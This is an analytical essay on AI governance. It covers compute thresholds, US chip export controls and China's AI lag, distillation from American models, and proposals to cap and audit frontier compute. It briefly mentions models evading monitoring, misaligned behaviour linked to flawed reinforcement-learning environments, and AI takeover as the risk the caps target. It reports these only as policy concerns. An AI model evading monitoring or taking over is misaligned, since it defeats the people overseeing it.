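| Large AI company; best model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with no revenue and $700 million in research spending; model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Basic duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Large software company; best model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
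| Small laboratory; model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A threshold based on company size has two advantages over one based on training compute. Revenue and research spending appear in a company's accounts, and a developer cannot reduce them by moving compute from one stage of training to another. But revenue measures commercial success, so a revenue test would include companies with harmless products and miss a well-funded start-up before its first sale. Anthropic's proposal requires both size and compute, which excludes the companies with harmless products but also exempts the start-up with the largest model in the table. Covering developers that met *either* test would include that start-up, but also the software company.

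A threshold could also apply to all the compute a developer uses in a year. About 10,500 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed more than 160 times as much, so OpenAI would be far above an annual threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP even if every model it trained was below that level. An annual threshold would fit a recommendation in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that not all thresholds should apply to individual models. Annual compute is probably a better measure for identifying the leading developers than the size of a training run, because it also includes experiments, synthetic data and inference. The threshold would need rules for cloud companies, whose chips mostly run other people's work.

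None of these thresholds covers someone who downloads a finished model and runs it with a very large token budget. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have placed duties on companies that supply compute, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. When someone uses a lot of compute without training a model, the company renting them the chips may be the only one able to notice.

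## What chip export controls have done to China's AI developers

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, which is the nearest thing to a real test of what limiting compute achieves. Chinese developers have worked around the controls, partly by renting chips in foreign data centres. The controls reduced Chinese developers' supply but not the leading developers', so any effect should appear in the gap between the two groups. For the same reason, they mainly test whether a government can hold back a rival and provide little evidence about delaying progress at the frontier.

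### Rules that kept changing

The October 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computes about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data more slowly, and sold it legally to Chinese companies until new rules covered it in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s. The ban on H800 sales had little visible effect on DeepSeek, one of China's best developers, for at least fourteen months because the company kept using chips it already had.

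In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China. The bureau required independent testing of the chips in the United States and asked Chinese buyers to screen their own customers.

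According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee counted 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved for sale to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If each chip were as fast as an H100, together they would provide about half the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

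Few of the Nvidia H200 chips licensed for sale to China reached the mainland. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first H200s arrived in August under Chinese import licences, and Chinese companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without explaining why (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

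Beijing restricts these imports because it wants China to depend less on American technology. For much of 2026, China's own government limited the supply of H200s more tightly than the United States did. American controls alone therefore cannot explain a shortage of chips in China that year, which makes the effect of those controls harder to measure.

The US tightened its export controls again in November, this time for rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to obtain a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide such a company with that much computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial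 recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see.

The same rule requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Sales to American companies are exempt if the seller reports them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that chip factories now have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. The rule also formally ends the Biden administration's worldwide licensing framework, which the government had never enforced.

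For the first four years of the controls, Chinese developers could often rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, called this "a real tool to sidestep" them, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Tang also describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

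### How much less compute China has

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten to one in late 2025 and predicted that it would grow.

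The ratio may have risen between these estimates, or the forecasters may have counted differently. For example, if a Chinese company rents 50,000 chips in Malaysia to train its models, an estimate based on where chips are will leave them out of China's total, while one based on who uses them will include them. Smuggled chips are even harder to count. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* includes chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for Huawei in its estimate of Chinese compute, which it describes as low.

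Comparing national totals also exaggerates the difference between individual developers, because American compute is spread over more companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. This ratio is more useful than the national one for predicting the gap between their best models.

The formula for a follower's lag, introduced earlier with the two-developer example, gives a rough prediction. It assumes that both developers use equally good algorithms and devote the same share of their compute to training. If compute grows fourfold a year on both sides, the expected lags are:

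| American advantage in compute | Algorithms improve 3x a year | Algorithms improve 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (leading developers) | 6 months | 5 months |
| 9-fold (whole countries) | 11 months | 8 months |

Even if effective compute is all that matters, a developer with less than a third of the leader's compute should be only about half a year behind. No compute-centric forecast with these growth rates implies that Chinese models should be years behind, though people who hear "nine to one" may expect it.

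### How far behind Chinese models are

Most public measures compare open-weight models with closed ones. They roughly indicate the gap between China and the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag from the day a proprietary model on public sale first reached the same score on a common index to the day the open model's weights became public. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. No open-weight model had done better by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. An analyst could therefore put the same model about two months behind by measuring at release, or about three months behind by measuring a month later.

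Epoch AI instead averages the gap over time, and finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind on its Capabilities Index since January 2026. The gap also depends on the skill measured. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

Tests that developers cannot see in advance produce larger gaps. *How far behind are open models?* uses about 110 results from nine public and eight private benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to what users would find on unfamiliar work. Eight benchmarks are a small sample, though, and they may simply test skills at which Chinese models are weaker.

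| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Common index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2 months |
| Common index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The time-horizon figure comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which found that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. In Mozilla's data, the frontier's time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so closing that gap takes 4.4 months. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November, closing it would take only 2.9 months. This shows a problem with measuring any gap in months, because the lag can shrink when the frontier accelerates even if the follower's models are no closer in capability.

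Trends over several years are even less certain. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, and has since fallen to 2–3.5 months. The study of 17 benchmarks finds that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1, one month later. Both findings can be true because R1, a reasoning model, was a large improvement on V3. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the frontier. China therefore appears to be catching up if the trend is measured from V3, but may appear to be falling behind if it is measured from R1.

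All these figures date the frontier by released models. American developers keep stronger models for internal use, so the figures probably understate the gap. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but those that publish their best weights are holding back less.

The lag doesn't depend on chips alone, either. Amazon is one of the world's five largest owners of AI compute, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, Amazon may have used only a small part of its compute for Ergo.

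### A small gap and a large deficit

Critics of the controls think these results are enough to make their case. China has perhaps a ninth of America's compute, and its best models are a few months behind. When Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, DW reported that it rivalled Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks with far less computing power and at a fraction of the cost. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that most customers would not pay ten to twenty times more for a model with 1% or 2% more knowledge. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief in Washington that the United States could lock in its lead through chip design, cloud computing and frontier research.

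These arguments refute the claim that chip controls would keep China far behind. They are weaker evidence that compute matters little, because the lag calculation above predicts a gap of about five or six months between the leading developers, and some measured gaps are shorter than that while others are longer.

Defenders of the controls give several reasons why the gap is small. Chinese companies stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips. A halt in sales also takes years to reduce what a company can train, as DeepSeek's H800s showed. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Complaints like this are useful evidence because Chinese developers have little reason to exaggerate the success of American policy, though they may hope to persuade Washington or Beijing to give them more chips.

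Smuggling and stockpiles explain why the United States has nine times as much compute as China rather than, say, twenty times. If that figure already includes the smuggled and stockpiled chips, they can't also explain why China is only a few months behind, as defenders of the controls want them to. Only chips missing from the count can explain that, and rented chips are the most likely to be missing.

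RAND gives a better explanation. Training one frontier model takes only a fraction of a large company's compute, so China can concentrate enough chips to produce one. But it lacks the compute to serve many customers, try many research ideas and support many strong companies at once. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares this to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make an excellent product but not in large numbers. On this account, the shortage would show in these other areas before it showed in the quality of China's best model.

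Publishing the weights partly makes up for the shortage, however. A developer without enough chips to serve millions of foreign customers can let them run the model on their own. American companies now build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. The controls may therefore limit Chinese developers' foreign earnings more than they limit how many people use Chinese models.

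In July 2025 the think tank CNAS predicted that the gap between US and Chinese AI would widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China. It argued that more compute allows better models, wider use and more experiments, each of which helps a country pull further ahead. On Epoch AI's index, the gap has widened slightly, from an earlier average of three months and seven points to four months and eight points. That change is too small to confirm the prediction, and other measures show the gap narrowing. But the controls did not steadily tighten, since Washington approved hundreds of thousands of additional chips within a year.

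### Learning from the leader's models

Distillation lets a follower benefit in part from the leader's compute. A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects its answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own "student" model on the rest. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that the practice had moved from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

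In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process in which OpenAI models wrote material in other languages and the researchers refined and scored it before using it to train smaller Qwen models.

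The final training step takes little compute. If each of the 10,750 examples were 5,000 tokens long, training a 72-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight H100s running at 30% of their peak speed would finish in under three hours. The Chinese team paid only for its queries to o1, because OpenAI had already paid for the much larger computation that made o1 able to write the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appealed to developers short of compute because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

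A developer that relies on distillation still needs enough chips to build a good base model, because a weak model learns little from even a very strong one. Before the distillation step in this example, Alibaba had pre-trained Qwen2.5-72B on about 18 trillion tokens. That took roughly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 300,000 times as much compute as the distillation. TechRadar therefore goes too far in concluding that distillation does not need the chips that American controls are meant to withhold. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

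It also works better for some skills than others. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown Foundation researcher who studied more than 60 Chinese military papers on the subject, said that teaching a model the reasoning behind an answer was much harder than getting it to give the right answer. This might help explain why the gap is larger on private benchmarks, although tuning to public tests would produce the same pattern.

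A developer that relies on distillation can only follow the leading developer. It gets better models to distill sooner when the leader speeds up, but if the leader stops, it can learn only what remains in the existing models before having to continue at the speed its own chips and researchers allow. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Because of this dependence, Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well.

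### The dispute over distillation

The US government has treated large-scale distillation as a threat since at least April 2026. That month Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that foreign actors, including China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models undetected (ASIS). The Next Web reported that in September three US security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale.

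When American officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called it a standard technique, according to one US official. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the American campaign against distillation as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially in open models.

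The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and gave no figures.

If distillation accounts for most of the catch-up, Chinese developers would be much further behind on their own, and the small gap understates the effect of chip controls. The United States would gain most by making its models harder to copy. If engineering and algorithms account for most of the catch-up, Chinese developers have found real substitutes for compute, and the critics are largely right. Anthropic argues for both tightening chip controls and disrupting distillation, but it competes with the companies it wants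 the government to restrict.

If American developers cut off most distillation and the gap then widened by several months, that would show distillation had been important. They have not managed this so far, and Chinese developers could also distil from one another's models or from American open-weight ones.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have achieved with unrestricted access to chips. Even the compute gap between American and Chinese developers is only partly due to the controls. American technology companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and Astral Codex Ten points out that China has had no equivalent boom.

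The earlier lag formula implies that a 3.5-fold compute advantage produces a six-month lag when algorithms improve threefold a year and compute grows fourfold. How much of that lag is due to the controls depends on how much more compute the leading American developer would have had than its Chinese counterpart without them. If the two would have had equal compute, the controls account for all six months. If the American developer would have had twice as much, it would have led by 3.3 months anyway, and the controls added 2.7. If it would have had 3.5 times as much, the controls added nothing.

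The controls may also have changed what Chinese companies did with the chips they had. They gave developers more reason to work on efficient training, just as earlier American export controls led Chinese firms to spend more on research. They also gave the Chinese government a reason to support domestic chipmakers, which would weaken future controls if those chipmakers succeed. The AI Futures Project expects that success to take years, because the Chinese chipmaker SMIC still produces worse chips at a higher cost.

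The evidence is therefore enough to reject the claim that chip sales restrictions, as the United States actually carried them out, would keep Chinese models years behind. It does not show that a well-enforced restriction would have failed, because the United States never maintained one. Weak enforcement also does not prove that stronger enforcement would have worked, which would require separate evidence that Chinese developers' progress depends on the chips they would have lost.

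The November 2026 rule could provide some evidence. If Chinese developers lose access to rented chips in 2027 and fall further behind, it will be much more plausible that rented compute had kept them close. If they lose access and the gap stays the same, critics will have their best evidence yet. Analysts would have to account for Beijing's import limits and for models trained before the rule took effect.

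### What a compute lead could be used for

Parrack argues that American policy has focused on the wrong advantage. A lead of a few months in model quality can disappear overnight if somebody steals the model, while the lead in compute is harder to lose. Parrack calls the compute lead multiyear, which is right if China's compute grows no more than threefold a year, because growing ninefold takes two years at that rate. At fourfold a year, the lead would be about 19 months.

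More compute lets a developer run more experiments and more AI researchers, but doubling both does not double the speed of research, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that an American developer with 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. This is close to the square root of 3.5, which amounts to assuming that four times the compute doubles the pace. With equally capable models, the American developer could match its rival's pace using less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers.

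The second use of the lead is deployment. Even if both countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, for work in the economy or for defence against cyberattacks. If China had one unit of compute and the United States nine, and each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI systems and China half a unit, a ratio of 17 to one.

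Parrack uses this to argue that the United States has room to slow its frontier research for safety. The argument depends partly on a single developer being able to use the advantage when it is needed. If the leading Chinese company held a quarter of its country's AI compute and the government gave it the rest, it would have four times as much as before, slightly more than the American company that used to have 3.5 times as much. The United States could pool its compute too, but its chips belong to competing companies. Parrack also considers the possibility that export controls fail while American developers are holding back. The nine-to-one ratio would then shrink while the United States was relying on it, so slowing down at home makes controls on chip sales abroad more important.

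## What a cap on compute would delay, and whether it could be verified

If the United States used its lead in compute to slow frontier research, as Parrack suggests it could, developers would need a rule about which compute to give up. A cap can apply to individual training runs, to all of a developer's chips, or to the share of its compute that goes into making models more capable.

| Does the cap limit this? | Cap on single training runs | Cap on all chips | Cap on the capabilities share |
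|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Experiments | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems doing research | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human researchers and purchased data | No | No | No |
| Serving customers and safety work | No | Yes | No |

A cap on the size of single training runs affects only the progress that comes from making runs larger, which is probably less than a third of the total since GPT-4. Research on algorithms continues, and developers can use the results in runs under the cap. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year and runs stay at 10²⁶ FLOP, a model trained two years from now will be as good as one that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train today.

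A government could instead temporarily stop developers from starting new frontier training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that this would build up a "software overhang", a store of better algorithms that nobody has used yet. After a one-year halt, the first permitted run would get the whole year's sixfold gain at once. A rival that stole the algorithms could use them before the halt ended. Lifland therefore wants to slow algorithmic research as well as training runs.

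A cap on all chips slows research but leaves the developer to decide what to give up, and the developer might turn away customers or cut safety work first. A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research removes that choice, and lets the developer keep buying chips and earning money from them. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends combining a hard cap on total research and development compute, a progressive tax below that level, and a limit on individual training runs in case developers evade the other two.

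### A 15% cap and a year's delay

The most concrete proposal is from Larsen and Dean, who would cap the share of compute used for capabilities work at 15%. They roughly estimate that starting the cap in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. The company in their illustration starts with about 66% of its compute in capabilities work, 19% in serving customers and 4% in other research.

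Two calculations show how a delay of that size could arise, although neither is Larsen and Dean's own. The simpler one treats the cap as a one-time loss of research compute. Cutting the share of compute used for capabilities work from 66% to 15% reduces that compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute keeps growing fourfold a year, capabilities work will have as much compute as it had before the cap after 13 months. If progress depends entirely on research compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, later capabilities arrive about 13 months late. The delay then stops growing, however long the cap lasts.

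If algorithms improve threefold a year whether or not the experiments are run, the cap reduces only training compute. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year and makes up the loss in about seven months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, this takes less than six months.

This leaves out AI systems that speed up research as they improve. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* includes them, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. It compares two companies whose compute stops growing at the same moment, one of which also loses nine-tenths of its compute. That company takes about six times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8 times) to get through takeoff, the rapid rise in capability that the model projects once AI does most of the research.

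Why six times rather than ten? Suppose a cut divides both experiments and training by k and makes progress N times slower. The company keeps its best model and continues to train it, but with only 1/k as much compute each month. To make any given advance at 1/N of the normal speed, it needs algorithms k/N times as efficient as an unrestricted company would have had at that point. These better algorithms partly make up for the missing chips, but they are also harder to improve further. With λ and β as in the research equation earlier,

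N = k^λ × (k/N)^β

The first factor is the direct effect of running fewer experiments, and the second is the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. Solving for N gives

N = k^((λ + β)/(1 + β))

If β is 1 and λ is 0.56, a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower, which matches the median estimate. The cut from 66% to 15% then makes it 3.2 times slower. If the intelligence explosion would otherwise have come six months after the cap began, it comes after 19 months, or 13 months late. The delay is shorter if research depends less on experiments:

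| λ (dependence of research on experiments) | Slowdown under a 15% cap | Delay of an event six months away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 times | 20 months |
| 0.56 | 3.2 times | 13 months |
| 0.25 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| 0 | 2.1 times | 7 months |

Even with λ at zero there is a delay of seven months, because the company also has less compute for training.

Both calculations can produce a delay of about a year, but this only weakly supports Larsen and Dean's figure. The six months until the intelligence explosion is an assumption, and if the explosion were a year away, the same cap would delay it by more than two years. The formula also keeps total compute fixed, but a real company would keep buying chips and recover sooner. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the first months after the cut, when progress is slowest. The value of λ in the AI Futures Project's model comes from a poll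 of AI researchers, and the model's forecasters are even less certain about how fast software is improving now.

Larsen and Dean think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI systems from taking over. They would use that time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

Limiting capabilities work to 15% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would still leave the equivalent of about 260,000 H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about a sixth of them for three months, and Barnett found that eight H100s had been enough for about half of past innovations. The cap would slow research by reducing how many experiments and AI researchers a company could run at once, but it would not prevent any particular innovation.

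### Logging, classifying and auditing

A rival or a regulator would want proof that a company was keeping to its 15%. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) uses "verification" to mean one party's ability to attest to what another is doing, such as the size and speed of a developer's computing resources. Larsen and Dean call their four-step version verified compute allocation disclosures.

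1. The company logs every job its chips run. For an experiment, the log records who owns the job, which chips it used and for how long, and which code and datasets it involved.
2. An AI system and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and estimates how much of its hardware sat idle.
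3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category really belonged in the capabilities category, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96% chance of including at least one misplaced project, though a reader would still have to recognise it as misplaced.

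Companies might misreport their compute use, but Larsen and Dean argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% could be using 21%. In the simpler calculation, this would reduce the delay from 13 months to 10.

Auditors can count hours more easily than they can tell capabilities research from safety research. For example, researchers can use a tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning to catch a model planning something harmful, and also to train the next model to be better at mathematics. Testing whether a powerful model is dangerous may mean first finding out how to get its best performance, which is also useful to product teams.

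Larsen and Dean would count compute as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer a rule that wrongly counts some harmless work to one that misses work that speeds up AI. They would also ignore activities that take little compute, since these hardly affect the total. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, because it would keep companies from using their remaining compute for safety. It would also count giving outsiders access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

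A broad definition would also make the reasoning tool compete with ordinary capabilities research for a share of the 15%, and a company under commercial pressure might well drop it. A narrow definition would protect such projects, but it would give companies a reason to present more of their research as safety work.

METR never completed its check of how Anthropic divides its compute, so there is little practical experience with this kind of verification. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff.

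### Plan A and undeclared projects

Auditing a company's logs is enough to verify a cap only if the company has no other chips and nobody else is training dangerous models. These conditions matter most for an international agreement, because each government will suspect the others of running secret projects.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, roughly speaking, everyone can see anything an AI researcher can see and run any experiment an AI researcher can run. A government that dislikes a line of research can propose a ban.

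Publishing the research removes most of the advantage developers get from secret algorithms, but it also lets an undeclared project use the world's best methods as soon as somebody discovers them. The project still lacks compute, so Plan A relies on governments being able to monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters become large enough, and governments have to monitor more clusters.

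That is why Anthropic's disclosure of how little compute its models had taken alarmed backslashN and other readers. Another commenter on the forum LessWrong, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that undeclared projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. The commenter reasoned that frontier models need less compute than people had thought, and that better algorithms seem easier to find, which matters more when developers have to publish them.

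Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute a model needs before dangerous capabilities appear. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that improvements since then have cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. Matching Fable 5 would then still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and a better model would take more.

These comments are informal and were written within hours of the disclosure, but simple arithmetic shows why they matter. A thousand H100s running at 30% of their peak speed perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so a secret cluster of that size would need about ten years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, then after about 15 months the same model will take only 10²⁵ FLOP, and the cluster could train it in a year. If models become dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP rather than 10²⁶, governments gain another 15 months.

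So Nesov is right that the starting point matters, but even a tenfold higher one adds little to a pause meant to last eleven years. A pause that long requires algorithms to improve much more slowly than they do now. Plan A would allow governments to slow that progress by banning some research, and capping experiments would also help. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about undeclared projects and says further work could significantly improve its analysis.

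Monitoring can also show only whether a developer is following an existing rule. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan details how to make compute visible to governments but gives them no procedure for deciding what to ban.

### Limits based on loss or capability

A limit could apply to what a model has learned rather than to the compute used to train it. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for going lower is a successor to today's practice of reading models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. At the 2026 pace that Cotra and Denain measured, a model would enter that range about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra, compared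 with almost three years at the earlier pace.

An important advantage of capping loss rather than FLOP is that a developer cannot avoid the cap by becoming more efficient, because loss falls whether the improvement comes from more compute, better algorithms or better data. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator, Tenobrus, who for this reason considers loss a much better basis for a cap than compute, though not necessarily the right basis.

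Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, he also thinks developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

Kaplan's third objection is that if a limit covered only pre-training, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

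Kaplan would therefore track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people want to prevent, but a developer can measure them only after building the model, whereas it can forecast loss fairly well before a training run begins.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, take a similar view of loss limits. They would support one but think other measures would work better. Today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. A loss limit also lets algorithmic research continue, which creates the overhang that Lifland warned about. They admit that their own cap has a version of this problem, since a company that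 abandoned it could immediately move its chips back to capabilities research. In the 66% example, that would more than quadruple its research compute.

Another kind of rule makes companies wait before they use a new model for AI research. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and that its chief executive, Amodei, wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a 14-day wait means the AI systems doing research have time horizons about 8% shorter than the newest model's. A 90-day wait makes them about 43% shorter.

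A 14-day wait is therefore a very mild restriction. elifland and romeo think longer waits would complement a compute cap, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more of its effect later.

### What outsiders can check

Compute is easier to observe than anything else a limit might be based on. Satellites can photograph data centres, and inspectors can count the chips inside.

| Basis for a limit | What an inspector needs | What outsiders can see without access |
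|---|---|---|
| Total chips | An inventory of every data centre | Large sites, their power supply and many chip sales |
| Single training runs | The developer's records of each run | Whether the developer has enough chips |
| Capabilities share | Logs of all work and descriptions of projects | Only what the developer publishes |
| Pretraining loss | The model before post-training, and a shared test text | Only what the developer publishes |
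| Capability after training | The newest internal model and a large token budget | The abilities of released models |

Published loss figures are not comparable, although loss looks like the most objective of the alternatives. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same 100-character sentence equally well, with a total loss of 15. If one divides it into 20 tokens and the other into 30, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.5, and the model with more tokens looks much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference.

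Developers would also have to use the same test text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble fairly easily. The text would have to stay secret, because a model that had trained on it would score too high. The third party would also need access to the model as it was before post-training, which developers of closed models do not normally offer.

Anyone can run capability tests on a released model, and several groups do, so outsiders can measure the best public models without the developers' cooperation. But a limit meant to prevent an intelligence explosion has to cover the models that companies use internally, which are often stronger. Even an evaluator with access to those models may not be able to share what it learns, as the redactions in METR's Anthropic assessment showed.

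Chips are the easiest to observe, but counting them does not show what they are being used for. Lifland concludes that almost every pacing rule short of switching the chips off needs an audit of how companies use them. A waiting period would need one too, because inspectors would have to check which models are running on which machines. Such an audit starts from the number of chips a company has, so counting chips remains useful even when the rule limits something else.

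Rival states could not yet rely on such audits to check each other. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by David (in Somerville), who is not an expert, reports that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Better tools would let governments turn the data centres back on for permitted work.
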